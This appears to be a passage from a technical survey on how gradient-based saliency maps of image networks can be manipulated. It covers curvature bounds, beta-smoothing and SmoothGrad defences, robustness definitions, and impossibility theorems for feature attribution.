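The constant $C$ depends on $m$ as well as on the weights. Where the score is nearly flat, the gradient is short, and a small change to the input can change its direction a lot. $C$ also grows very fast with depth. In a six-layer network whose weights each have a norm of 10, $\tilde{C}$ is more than $10^{12}$. The second inequality is useful because its limit is proportional to $\beta$, which is the reason for replacing ReLU with softplus as a defence.

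### A network with two inputs

The smallest example that shows the effect is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1) + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2).$$

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid function, so the gradient is $(\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x_1),\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x_2))$. Moving $x_1$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ raises the first term by exactly 0.01 for any $\beta$, because $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) - \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(-z) = z$. To keep the output constant, $x_2$ has to fall from 5 to about 4.99.

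| | $\beta = 1000$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient entry, before and after | 0.00005, 0.99995 | 0.4975, 0.5025 |
| Second gradient entry, before and after | 1, 1 | 0.9933, 0.9932 |
| Angle through which the gradient turns | 45° | 0.23° |
| Largest curvature on the path | 192 | 0.18 |
| Length of the path | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Limit from the theorem (curvature × length) | 4.6 | 0.0041 |
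| Actual change in $n$ | 0.77 | 0.0040 |

With $\beta = 1000$, the first feature goes from irrelevant to as relevant as the second, although neither the input nor the output changes noticeably. With $\beta = 1$, the same step barely changes the explanation.

The last two rows also show that the theorem's limit is nearly exact for $\beta = 1$ but useless for $\beta = 1000$, where it exceeds 2, the most that two vectors of length one can differ. The path crosses a single sharp bend and is otherwise straight, but the limit is calculated as if the whole path were as curved as the bend.

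### An upper limit on manipulation

The theorem limits how far an explanation can move, but it does not prove that an attacker can move it that far or in a chosen direction. In the two-input network, for example, both gradient entries are sigmoids and lie between 0 and 1, so no input produces a map with a negative entry, however large $\beta$ is. High curvature in only one direction, like that of a drinking straw, lets the attacker turn the gradient in only one way. Copying the explanation of a cat onto a photograph of a dog requires enough curvature in many directions at once. The evidence that image classifiers have such curvature is experimental.

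The theorem implies that if $n$ changes by $D$ along a path of length $s$ on the surface, the curvature somewhere nearby must be at least $D/s$. Dombrowski and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude from the success of their attack that the curvature is large, but they did not measure it on the attacked networks. They show curvature only in a contour plot of a small random network with two inputs and 50 hidden units, where the lines are visibly smoother with $\beta = 1$ than with ReLU.

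The more pixels an image has, the less curvature is needed to change its explanation. In the 2019 experiment, the mean squared error between original and manipulated photographs was below 0.001. At 0.001, the squared changes to 150,528 values add up to about 150, so the straight-line distance between the two images is about 12. A path shaped like a quarter circle with a radius of 9 would span that distance and turn the gradient through a right angle. Its curvature is only 0.11, less than that of the two-input network with $\beta = 1$. A change too small to see in any one pixel can therefore be a step in input space long enough for a moderately curved surface to turn the gradient. CIFAR-10 images have 1/49 as many values, so the same change per pixel covers a seventh of the distance and needs seven times the curvature to turn the gradient as far. This fits the observation by Ghorbani's team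 that the maps of small images are harder to disturb.

### Kinks and outputs that shift

The theorem leaves out two things that occur in practice. The attacked networks use ReLU, which is the limit of softplus as $\beta$ goes to infinity, so $\beta C$ is infinite for them. Real attacks also change the output slightly, so the manipulated image is not exactly on $S$. Dombrowski and colleagues address both in their 2020 follow-up.

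For ReLU they work through a network with two inputs,

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}\left(\tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \mathrm{relu}\left(\tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Each of the example network's lines of equal output consists of three straight pieces joined at two kinks. The gradient is $(0.71, -0.71)$ on the first piece, where only the second unit is active, $(1.41, 0)$ on the middle piece, where both are active, and $(0.71, 0.71)$ on the last. It turns by 45° at each kink and is constant between kinks. At an output of 0.01, the kinks are only 0.014 apart, and crossing both reverses the sign of the second feature's relevance. For ReLU networks with any number of layers, the follow-up replaces curvature times distance with a bound that counts kinks, in which the squared change in the gradient is at most the number of kinks on the path times the product of all squared weight norms.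 In the example, this bound is 8 and the actual value is 2.

To allow for a shifting output, the follow-up drops the surface altogether. If the norm of the Hessian is at most $H^*$ everywhere, then

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x')\| \le H^* \cdot (\text{length of any path from } x \text{ to } x').$$

The path may now be a straight line, so the geodesic distance no longer matters. This changes the first lesson of the 2019 paper. The newer bound applies even to a small neighbourhood around the waist of the peanut, where Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the neighbourhood contains two separate pieces of the contour. If two similar inputs have very different gradients, the Hessian must be large somewhere on the straight line between them, however far apart they are along the surface.

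The newer bound has a weakness of its own, since it limits the change in the raw gradient. Suppose a developer divides a network's scores by ten. The Hessian shrinks tenfold and so does the bound, but the heatmap, rescaled for display, is as easy to manipulate as before. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, object to plain Hessian norms for this reason and divide by the length of the gradient:

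$$\mathcal{C}_g(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 g(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The numerator is the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a vector, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio bounds the relative change in the gradient. It is close to the quantity in the second step of the 2019 proof, so on this point the 2019 theorem suited heatmaps better than the later one.

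*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar analysis using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the input itself. To a first approximation, the gradient changes by at most that eigenvalue times the size of the perturbation. This approximation can miss a sharp bend a short distance away. For the raw scores of a ReLU network, it would predict no change, because the Hessian is zero between the kinks. Wang and colleagues avoid the zero Hessian by using the training loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and is therefore curved even where the scores are linear.

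### A bound from a single-layer model

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive bounds for both Gradient and Integrated Gradients. They consider a model with one layer and one output, $f(x) = A(w \cdot x)$, where $A$ is a smooth activation function and $w$ holds the weights. For Gradient, they find

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le \sup_z |A''(z)|\; \|w\|^2\; \|x' - x\|.$$

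With softplus, the first factor is $\beta/4$, so this bound has the same form as the Berlin bound, but it doesn't describe the same attack. This model's gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so the bound covers only changes in the gradient's length, which a rescaled heatmap doesn't show. The model's surfaces of equal output are flat, and an attacker who keeps the output constant cannot change the explanation.

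The result for Integrated Gradients adds more:

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le \left(\sup_z |A'(z)|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup_z |A''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - \bar{x}\|\right)\|x' - x\|.$$

The first term remains when the curvature is zero, because the method multiplies by each feature's distance from the baseline $\bar{x}$. The second term grows with the whole input's distance from the baseline. That distance is about 194 for a mid-grey ImageNet picture and a black baseline, although Bhusal and colleagues call the dependence benign. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-input network whose score has a ridge. Neighbouring points on either side of the ridge can have very different Integrated Gradients, because the lines to them from the baseline pass through regions where the score has different gradients.

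Bhusal and colleagues also compared deeper networks trained in the ordinary way with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to cause errors. The maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less under random noise, but they changed more relative to the change in the output. For Gradient on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55. A network can evidently become less sensitive to its input overall without its gradient turning more slowly along the surface, though the ratio may have risen only because the outputs of these networks change less.

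### Curvature in trained networks

In their 2020 follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues directly tested the link between $\beta$, curvature and explanations. They trained small six-layer networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch with different values of $\beta$ and measured the norm of the Hessian. Reducing $\beta$ from 10 to 1 lowered the norm nearly in proportion, from 504 to 59, while accuracy stayed at 85.6%. The correlation between Gradient maps before and after the strongest noise rose from 0.34 to 0.61.

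Training could have cancelled the effect of $\beta$ by rescaling the weights, because a network with $\beta = 10$ computes exactly the same function as one with $\beta = 1$ whose first-layer weights are ten times larger and last-layer weights ten times smaller, with the biases adjusted to match. However, the norms of the weights hardly changed during training.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured the principal curvatures of decision boundaries. Two classes have equal scores on such a boundary, so it is also a surface of equal output for the difference between their scores. At points on the boundary for 50 CIFAR-10 test images, they always found both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was notably larger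 in the directions that lead to the boundary soonest than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

These measurements confirm that trained networks have strongly and unevenly curved surfaces of equal output. An attacker who can pick directions therefore has an advantage over random noise. Still, Paiton and colleagues looked at the border between classes rather than the surface through the image, and they did not compute explanations. They leave ReLU networks to future work.

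### Explanations other than the gradient

Theorem 1 covers the normalized gradient and nothing else. The 2019 experiments manipulated LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Pattern Attribution as well, and Dombrowski and colleagues took this as a strong hint that similar theorems hold for such methods. They did not prove one. Their 2020 data suggest that the curvature of the surface is only part of the story. On one ReLU network, with the same noise added to the same images, the mean correlation between the old and new maps was:

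| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.91 |

The network and its surfaces are the same in every row, so the differences come from the explanation methods. A high value does not protect a method against an attacker, since the targeted attack succeeded on LRP too. A high value may not even be a merit, because a map that does not depend on the model would also stay the same. Wang and colleagues excluded Guided Backpropagation from their study because its maps may not depend on the model.

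Some methods explain a transformer's output by displaying its attention weights, which measure how much each part of the input draws on the others, as a map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proves that the possible change in such a map depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, rather than on curvature. The standard softmax operation makes the weights sum to one, so they can change little if they must always be nearly equal. If they can concentrate on a few parts of the input, an attacker may be able to shift them elsewhere. A high learning rate reduces a network's curvature but also lets its attention weights concentrate, so it can make gradient maps more robust and attention maps less so.

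Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how far an attacker could turn the gradient of networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average was 0.61 (about 36°) for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.11 (about 6°) for the transformer ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 results varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Transformers had seemed the more fragile of the two in the EXIAA experiments, but those used a different explanation method and a cruder attack.

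## Smoothing the explanation as a defence

Theorem 1's limit on how far a map can move is proportional to $\beta$, so a defender can tighten the limit by lowering $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues propose doing this only for the explanation, a method they call beta-smoothing. The user copies the network with all its weights, replaces every ReLU in the copy with softplus at a small $\beta$, and runs the explanation method on the copy. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions, so beta-smoothing cannot reduce accuracy, and it needs no retraining. A $\beta$ of around 1 works well in practice, and the team used 0.8 in its attack experiments.

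SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017 to make heatmaps less grainy, leaves the network alone and changes the input. It adds random noise to the image several times, explains each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$h_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x - \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smoothing might undo a manipulation because the false map depends on exactly where the attacker has placed the image in input space, and the noisy copies lie well away from that spot. By a rough calculation, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 moves an ImageNet photograph a distance of about 58, while the 2019 attack moved its images by at most about 12.

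Noppel and Wressnegger mention two variants of noise averaging, UniGrad by Wang and colleagues, which uses uniform noise, and NoiseGrad, which adds the noise to the network's weights. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses a closed formula to soften the units' on-off decisions, as beta-smoothing roughly does, and also combines this with noise averaging. Noise averaging works with any explanation method and any type of model, while beta-smoothing requires the network's parameters and an activation function with a kink to round off.

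### A theorem for one layer

Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper connects the two methods. For a network with a single ReLU unit, $g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(w \cdot x)$, and its softplus counterpart $g_\beta(x) = \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(w \cdot x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim p_\beta}\left[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\right] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2}.$$

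The left side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, and the right side is a beta-smoothed gradient.

In the proof, the gradient of the ReLU unit is $w$ when $w \cdot x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so its average over noisy copies of the input is $w$ times the share of copies for which the unit is active. Only noise along the direction of $w$ can switch the unit on or off, and the unit multiplies that noise by $\|w\|$. Under the density $p_\beta$, this share equals $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta\, w \cdot x / \|w\|)$, which is the slope of softplus with parameter $\beta/\|w\|$ at $w \cdot x$. For a unit with one input of 0.2, a weight of 1 and $\beta = 10$, the noise turns the unit off in 12% of the copies, so the average slope is 0.88, the same as the slope of softplus at that point.

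SmoothGrad uses normal noise, but $p_\beta$ closely resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$. Replacing $p_\beta$ with this normal distribution changes the average slope by less than 0.02.

Dombrowski and colleagues stress that the theorem holds for one layer only. It fails when a second ReLU is added. The function $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x))$ is identical to $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of ½ at $x = 0$ for both. Beta-smoothing gives ½ for the single unit but ⅓ for the pair, whatever the value of $\beta$, because it smooths both units and multiplies their slopes.

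In a deep network, SmoothGrad adds noise only at the input, and earlier layers transform it before it reaches later units, whereas beta-smoothing rounds every unit by the same amount. Softplus also always returns more than ReLU (0.87 instead of 0 at $z = 0$ with $\beta = 0.8$), and this excess passes to the next layer. The link between the two methods in deep networks is therefore empirical. Dombrowski's team found that the two methods produce similar maps, which are much less noisy than plain Gradient maps. As $\beta$ falls, the Gradient maps also start to resemble those of LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Pattern Attribution.

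### What each method costs

A beta-smoothed Gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies. The difference matters more for methods that already need many passes. Integrated Gradients with 30 steps, the setting in the Berlin experiments, needs 30 passes with beta-smoothing and between 300 and 1,500 with SmoothGrad. Noppel and Wressnegger prefer smooth activation functions because they require less computation.

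Even 50 noisy copies may be too few for a stable explanation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) measures how much SmoothGrad maps differ between a test input and ten randomly chosen neighbours. The largest difference approached zero on all three datasets, but levelled off only at about 200 copies. The test favours SmoothGrad because the noise had ten times the standard deviation of the shift between the input and its neighbours, so their noisy copies largely overlap. Because the neighbours were random, the result is also weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who chooses the shift.

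### Recovering the original map

The 2019 paper first tests smoothing against an attacker who does not expect it. Dombrowski and colleagues took images they had manipulated against the ordinary ReLU network and recomputed their maps with lower and lower $\beta$. The maps stopped resembling the target and resembled the original explanation again. The paper shows maps at $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, and plots the median correlations for Gradient and LRP with the 10th and 90th percentiles. The team reports that the recovery works for all six explanation methods. SmoothGrad had the same effect when they averaged over 10 noisy copies and gradually increased the noise.

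Smoothing works without detecting the attack, because the defender can smooth every map. But the attacker optimised the images with $\beta$ between 10 and 100, and the defence then used a value far outside that range. An attacker who knew about the defence would optimise against the smoothed map from the start.

### Attacking the smoothed map directly

The team also tried such an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. It ran 100 targeted attacks on each of three kinds of map (unsmoothed, beta-smoothed with $\beta = 0.8$, and SmoothGrad) for both Gradient and LRP. In most runs, the smoothed maps ended up less similar to their targets than the unsmoothed ones by all three measures. SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing did about equally well. In a further comparison, beta-smoothing made all six explanation methods more robust. The paper shows these results as scatter plots, with one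 point per run and correlations marked from 0.2 to 0.8, and does not state medians.

Attacks on the smoothed maps changed the images as much as attacks on the unsmoothed maps, or somewhat more, but still achieved a poorer match. Softplus at $\beta = 0.8$ has a useful second derivative over a wide range, so the search always has a direction to follow. The defence therefore doesn't rely on depriving the attacker of gradients. Such reliance is a common reason why defences against wrong labels fail against well-designed attacks.

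However, the attacks on beta-smoothed maps were shorter than those on unsmoothed maps. The paper's supplement lists only 200 to 500 steps for five of the six explanation methods, most of which had 1,500 without smoothing. The steps were also mostly smaller. A shorter search may be enough on a smoother function, but the paper does not show whether a longer one would have brought the maps closer to their targets. The evidence for SmoothGrad is stronger on this point because those attacks ran for the full 1,500 steps, with larger steps than in the attacks on unsmoothed maps.

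Theory cannot settle the matter for images of this size. Lowering $\beta$ from 100 to 0.8 divides the factor $\beta$ in Theorem 1 by 125, which does little when the constant beside it can exceed $10^{12}$. A different bound applies to SmoothGrad at any depth. If the gradient is never longer than $B$, then with infinitely many noisy copies

$$\|h_{\text{SG}}(x) - h_{\text{SG}}(x')\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{B}{\sigma}\;\|x - x'\|.$$

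Two vectors of length at most $B$ can never differ by more than $2B$, so the bound is informative only for distances below about $2.5\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ that is less than 0.4, whereas the 2019 attack allowed distances up to 12. The evidence that both methods resist realistic perturbations therefore comes from experiments, and its strength depends on how hard the experimenters tried to break the methods. Certified versions of smoothing, such as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), aim at guarantees for a stated distance.

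### Attacks that do more than add

All the attacks so far are additive, meaning they add a small number to each pixel. In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) asked whether smoothed maps also withstand other kinds of change. They evaluated the quality and robustness of two families of defence, one that smooths the explanation map and one that smooths the network's decision surface. They drew their attacks from the literature on fooling classifiers, which contains many non-additive perturbations, such as shifting parts of a picture very slightly or changing its colours according to a common rule.

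Smoothed explanations were robust primarily against additive attacks. Attackers could still manipulate them by combining additive and non-additive changes. In the doctoral thesis that includes this study, *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Ajalloeian (2023) concludes more broadly that attackers can manipulate explanation methods whose inventors had called them robust.

One possible geometric reason is that smoothing reduces how much a map changes per unit of distance in input space, but this distance is a poor measure of what people notice. If neighbouring pixels in a photograph typically differ by 0.1, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel moves it a distance of about 39, more than three times the distance of the additive attack, and hardly anyone would see it. An attacker who can warp the image can therefore change the gradient's direction more for the same visible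 change.

Such an attack takes more computation, because the attacker has to coordinate two kinds of change while keeping the output constant. The Berlin team's adaptive attack was a fair test of the threat the team had defined, but the later study showed that this definition was too narrow. A developer who relies on smoothing today should assume that it stops an attacker using the published 2019 method and slows down a more determined one.

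Ajalloeian and colleagues also compared the quality of the maps and found that smoothed explanations were better than plain Gradient maps in some settings and worse in others. The thesis similarly finds that no explanation method is best on every test and that the choice should depend on the task.

### Whether the smoothed map still explains the deployed network

The most serious objection to beta-smoothing is that the map describes the softplus copy rather than the network that makes the predictions. This would be a problem even without an attacker. In the two-input example, the copy with $\beta = 1$ gives the first feature a relevance of about 0.5 on both sides of the bend, although a ReLU network ignores that feature on one side and counts it fully on the other. The difference can be large in real networks too. The maps from DenseNet's softplus copy already differed from the original network's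 at values of $\beta$ below 30, and the defence uses a value around 1.

Dombrowski and colleagues offer a partial answer with a pixel-flipping test on the whole ImageNet validation set. They ranked the pixels of each image by relevance, set them to zero starting with the most relevant, and tracked the network's accuracy. A good map makes accuracy drop quickly because the pixels it ranks highest are the ones the network needs. Beta-smoothed Gradient maps did better than plain ones and about as well as SmoothGrad. By this test, the smoothed copy's map is a more useful guide to what the original network relies on than the original's own Gradient map. The test has weaknesses, because images with many zeroed pixels are unlike the training data, and the result depends on the replacement value and the order of removal.

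SmoothGrad has a better claim to describe the deployed network, since every map in the average comes from it. What changes is the question: the average describes how the network behaves in a neighbourhood of the image, while the gradient describes a single point. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat this change as a loss of faithfulness. In their analysis, a smoothed map is the exact gradient of some other function $\tilde{g}$, usually one that nobody writes down, and they define the explanation gap as

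$$\mathcal{G}(g, \tilde{g}) = \int \left\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla \tilde{g}(x)\right\|^2 dx,$$

taken over the training data. Averaging over normal noise shrinks a ripple of frequency $\omega$ in the network's function by the factor $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so the sharpest features disappear first. These may be noise to a human viewer, but ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels, and a smoothed map would hide this.

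Since $\tilde{g}$ is rarely available, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly. They compute the average spatial frequency of a map, which is high when relevance changes sharply from pixel to pixel. They then record how much an explanation method changes this frequency compared with Gradient. The table gives their averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Network | Frequency: Gradient | Frequency: SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
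|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design trained with softplus, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

On the first network, SmoothGrad had the largest gap of the seven methods, but it barely changed the maps of the vision transformer, whose activation function is already smooth. The gap is a crude estimate, because two maps can differ a good deal and still have almost the same average frequency. Integrated Gradients, for example, has a gap of only 0.007 on the first network even though it multiplies the accumulated gradient by the pixel values. The definition also gives Gradient a gap of zero, which presupposes that the other methods should be judged against it. A user who wants to know what the network does with similar images, and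 not only with these exact pixel values, has reason to prefer SmoothGrad's average.

Researchers also disagree about how stable a map should be. Sarpong and Commey describe the mathematical remedy for manipulation as a limit on how much the map can change per unit of change in the input, and regard SmoothGrad as an approximation to it. Dombrowski and colleagues had criticised such limits in 2019, arguing that if a tiny perturbation drastically changes the network's output, the explanation should change too, to show why. They thought it better to limit curvature along the surface of equal output. But beta-smoothing is less selective, because a smaller $\beta$ lowers the limit on the whole Hessian and so restricts how fast the gradient can change in every direction, including those in which the output changes.

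Beta-smoothing has a further drawback for a reviewer who doesn't trust the operator. It takes predictions from one network and explanations from another, an arrangement that makes system manipulation possible. An honest operator can show that the two networks have the same weights, but the reviewer then has to check this and agree on a value of $\beta$.

The second row of the table suggests that training the network with softplus from the beginning avoids the problem. When Mehrpanah and colleagues did this, the network's plain Gradient maps were smoother than the SmoothGrad maps of the ReLU network, and they explained the same network that made the predictions. Softplus networks usually take longer to train, and the study did not test them against attacks.

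## What a robust explanation is, and how networks are trained or certified to give one

Smoothing works on a network that is already trained. Developers can also train a network so that its explanations are hard to manipulate, or prove that no change below a certain size will alter them. Both approaches require a definition of a robust explanation, and the definitions in use are not always consistent.

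### Definitions of robustness

Noppel assembles the definitions in the literature from a few common parts. Take an input $x$ and an altered version $\tilde{x}$. Let $d$ measure the distance between inputs and $D$ the distance between explanation maps. A definition then places one of three requirements on the two maps:

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bounded rate of change | $D(h(x), h(\tilde{x})) \le \kappa\, d(x, \tilde{x})$ |
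| Bounded difference | $D(h(x), h(\tilde{x})) \le \eta$ |
| Equality | $h(x) = h(\tilde{x})$ |

One may multiply either map by a positive number before comparing them, because software usually rescales maps for display. Many definitions cover only pairs of nearby inputs, with $d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$. Many also require both inputs to have the same predicted class, because maps for "dog" and "cat" explain different predictions and may reasonably differ.

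The stricter of these definitions imply the weaker ones, and equality is the strictest. A bounded rate implies a bounded difference for nearby inputs. For example, if the rate is at most $\kappa = 2$ and two inputs are within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of each other, their maps differ by at most 0.2. A bounded difference does not imply a bounded rate. A map that jumps by 0.15 can still meet the limit of 0.2, but its rate is unbounded because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps this way at the network's kinks, whereas softplus with a finite $\beta$ gives the gradient a bounded rate.

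Some definitions of robustness become extreme when they apply to every input. If no small change to any input may alter its explanation map, then all images must have the same map, because a series of small changes can turn any image into any other. By the same reasoning, a limit on how fast the map changes between nearby inputs also holds between distant ones. This reasoning fails if the definition covers only inputs of the same class, because these may form separate regions with no path between them inside the class.

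The proofs that Noppel lists cover one input at a time. For example, Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper bounds the difference in a neighbourhood around one image, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the image. Noppel shows that in some two-class problems no single neighbourhood size works for every image.

Noppel and Wressnegger report that different authors define "attributional robustness" differently. Wang and colleagues mean a bound on how fast an explanation changes as the input changes, while Ivankay and colleagues mean a bound on how much explanations differ between nearby inputs of the same class. The Gradient map of a ReLU network could meet Ivankay's definition but violate Wang's.

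The chosen definition of robustness also determines which attackers a defence can stop. Requiring similar maps for all nearby inputs, whatever their class, hinders an attacker who wants to change the map, but helps one who wants to flip the label while the map still looks innocuous. Requiring the map to change visibly whenever the label does would instead help an attacker who wants both to change and does not care how.

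### Robust maps can be useless

None of the definitions above guarantees a faithful map, because they compare maps with one another and not with the network. An explanation method that returns the same map for every input satisfies all three requirements, since no attacker can change its output, but users learn nothing about the network from it.

A robustness test gives a perfect score to a map that stays the same for every input, whether or not that map is correct. Gradient correctly returns such a map for the toy malware detector, because the detector is linear. A deep network's sensitivities vary from input to input, so a constant map would misdescribe it almost everywhere.

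### A conflict between robustness and advice

It is hard to define a faithful explanation map for a deep network, so some researchers ask instead whether an explanation helps people with a particular task. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study recourse, which means advice on how to change an unfavourable decision. They treat the explanation map as a direction in which to move the input and ignore its length. A method is recourse sensitive if following this direction gets the person a good enough result whenever one is within reach. They call a method robust if its map changes continuously with the input, which is a weaker requirement than a bounded rate of change.

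Their main theorem has four premises:

1. The benefit to the person depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
2. There is an output at which staying put is not good enough but moving to some other output is.
3. The person can move the input only a limited distance. Within that distance they may change any features, at most a fixed number of features, or move only in certain directions.
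4. The possible inputs include a line segment longer than that distance, and the person is free to move along it.

The conclusion is that there is a continuous model for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

A score with one feature, $f(x) = x^2$, shows why. Suppose a person can move $x$ by at most 1 and needs to raise the score by at least 0.5. Moving right by 1 changes the score by $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. By symmetry, moving left by 1 is enough if $x \le 0.25$. The map must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. A continuous map has to pass through zero in between, where it gives no direction even though either would work.

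SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must fail for some models. Here it returns $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$. Integrated Gradients does worse on another of the team's examples, $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, where the person wants to lower the score. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at zero. Someone at $x = 2$ who follows it moves left, towards $x = 0$, where the score is highest.

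Some models do not have this conflict. A map can be both continuous and recourse sensitive for a linear classifier, or whenever the inputs with the preferred outcome form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. The map can then point to the nearest such input. However, adding a single quadratic feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models used in practice. If only one property is possible, they would keep recourse sensitivity, since the purpose of such an explanation is to give advice. They also suggest showing people all the directions that work instead of choosing one.

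The theorem does not rule out a bounded difference, which allows small jumps. But if software rescales every map to length one, the map in the $x^2$ example jumps from −1 to 1, the largest jump possible. An attacker who can nudge an application across such a point can choose which of two valid pieces of advice the applicant sees. A large change in a map therefore does not prove that the new map is false.

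### What relevance cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from relevance how the model behaves near an input. Their main theorem covers explanation methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. In a complete method, the relevances sum to the model's score minus its average score over a chosen baseline. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature has the relevance it would have if its function were the whole model.

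Consider three models with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Score | Relevance at $x = 1$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Score rises |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | Score falls |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | No effect |

Each model scores 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the relevance to be 1. A user who sees only this number cannot tell the models apart. Gradient would distinguish them, returning 1, −1 and 0.

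The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that, for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models contains every continuation that consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

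Suppose the user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score, and applies any rule whatsoever to the relevance. Let specificity be the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability that it recognises the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Random guessing achieves the same. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any relevance value, some model has both.

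Trained networks need not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether five explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but none of the five methods was clearly better than chance on images. For small enough changes, Gradient provably identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, they recommend changing the feature and querying the model repeatedly.

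*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear explanation obviously cannot capture a model with many linear pieces. It gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes assigning relevance to groups of features instead. The criticism seems misplaced, since the theorem needs only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood, and the three models in the table are just as simple.

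Both impossibility results hold without an attacker, so even if a developer made Integrated Gradients perfectly robust, a loan applicant still could not tell from its maps whether a higher income would help.

### Training for low curvature

In their 2020 follow-up, Dombrowski and colleagues propose three ways to train networks whose gradients turn slowly. The most direct adds the squared norm of the Hessian at each training image to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_0$:

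$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\zeta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 picture. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore estimate its norm. They draw a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and use

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2.$$

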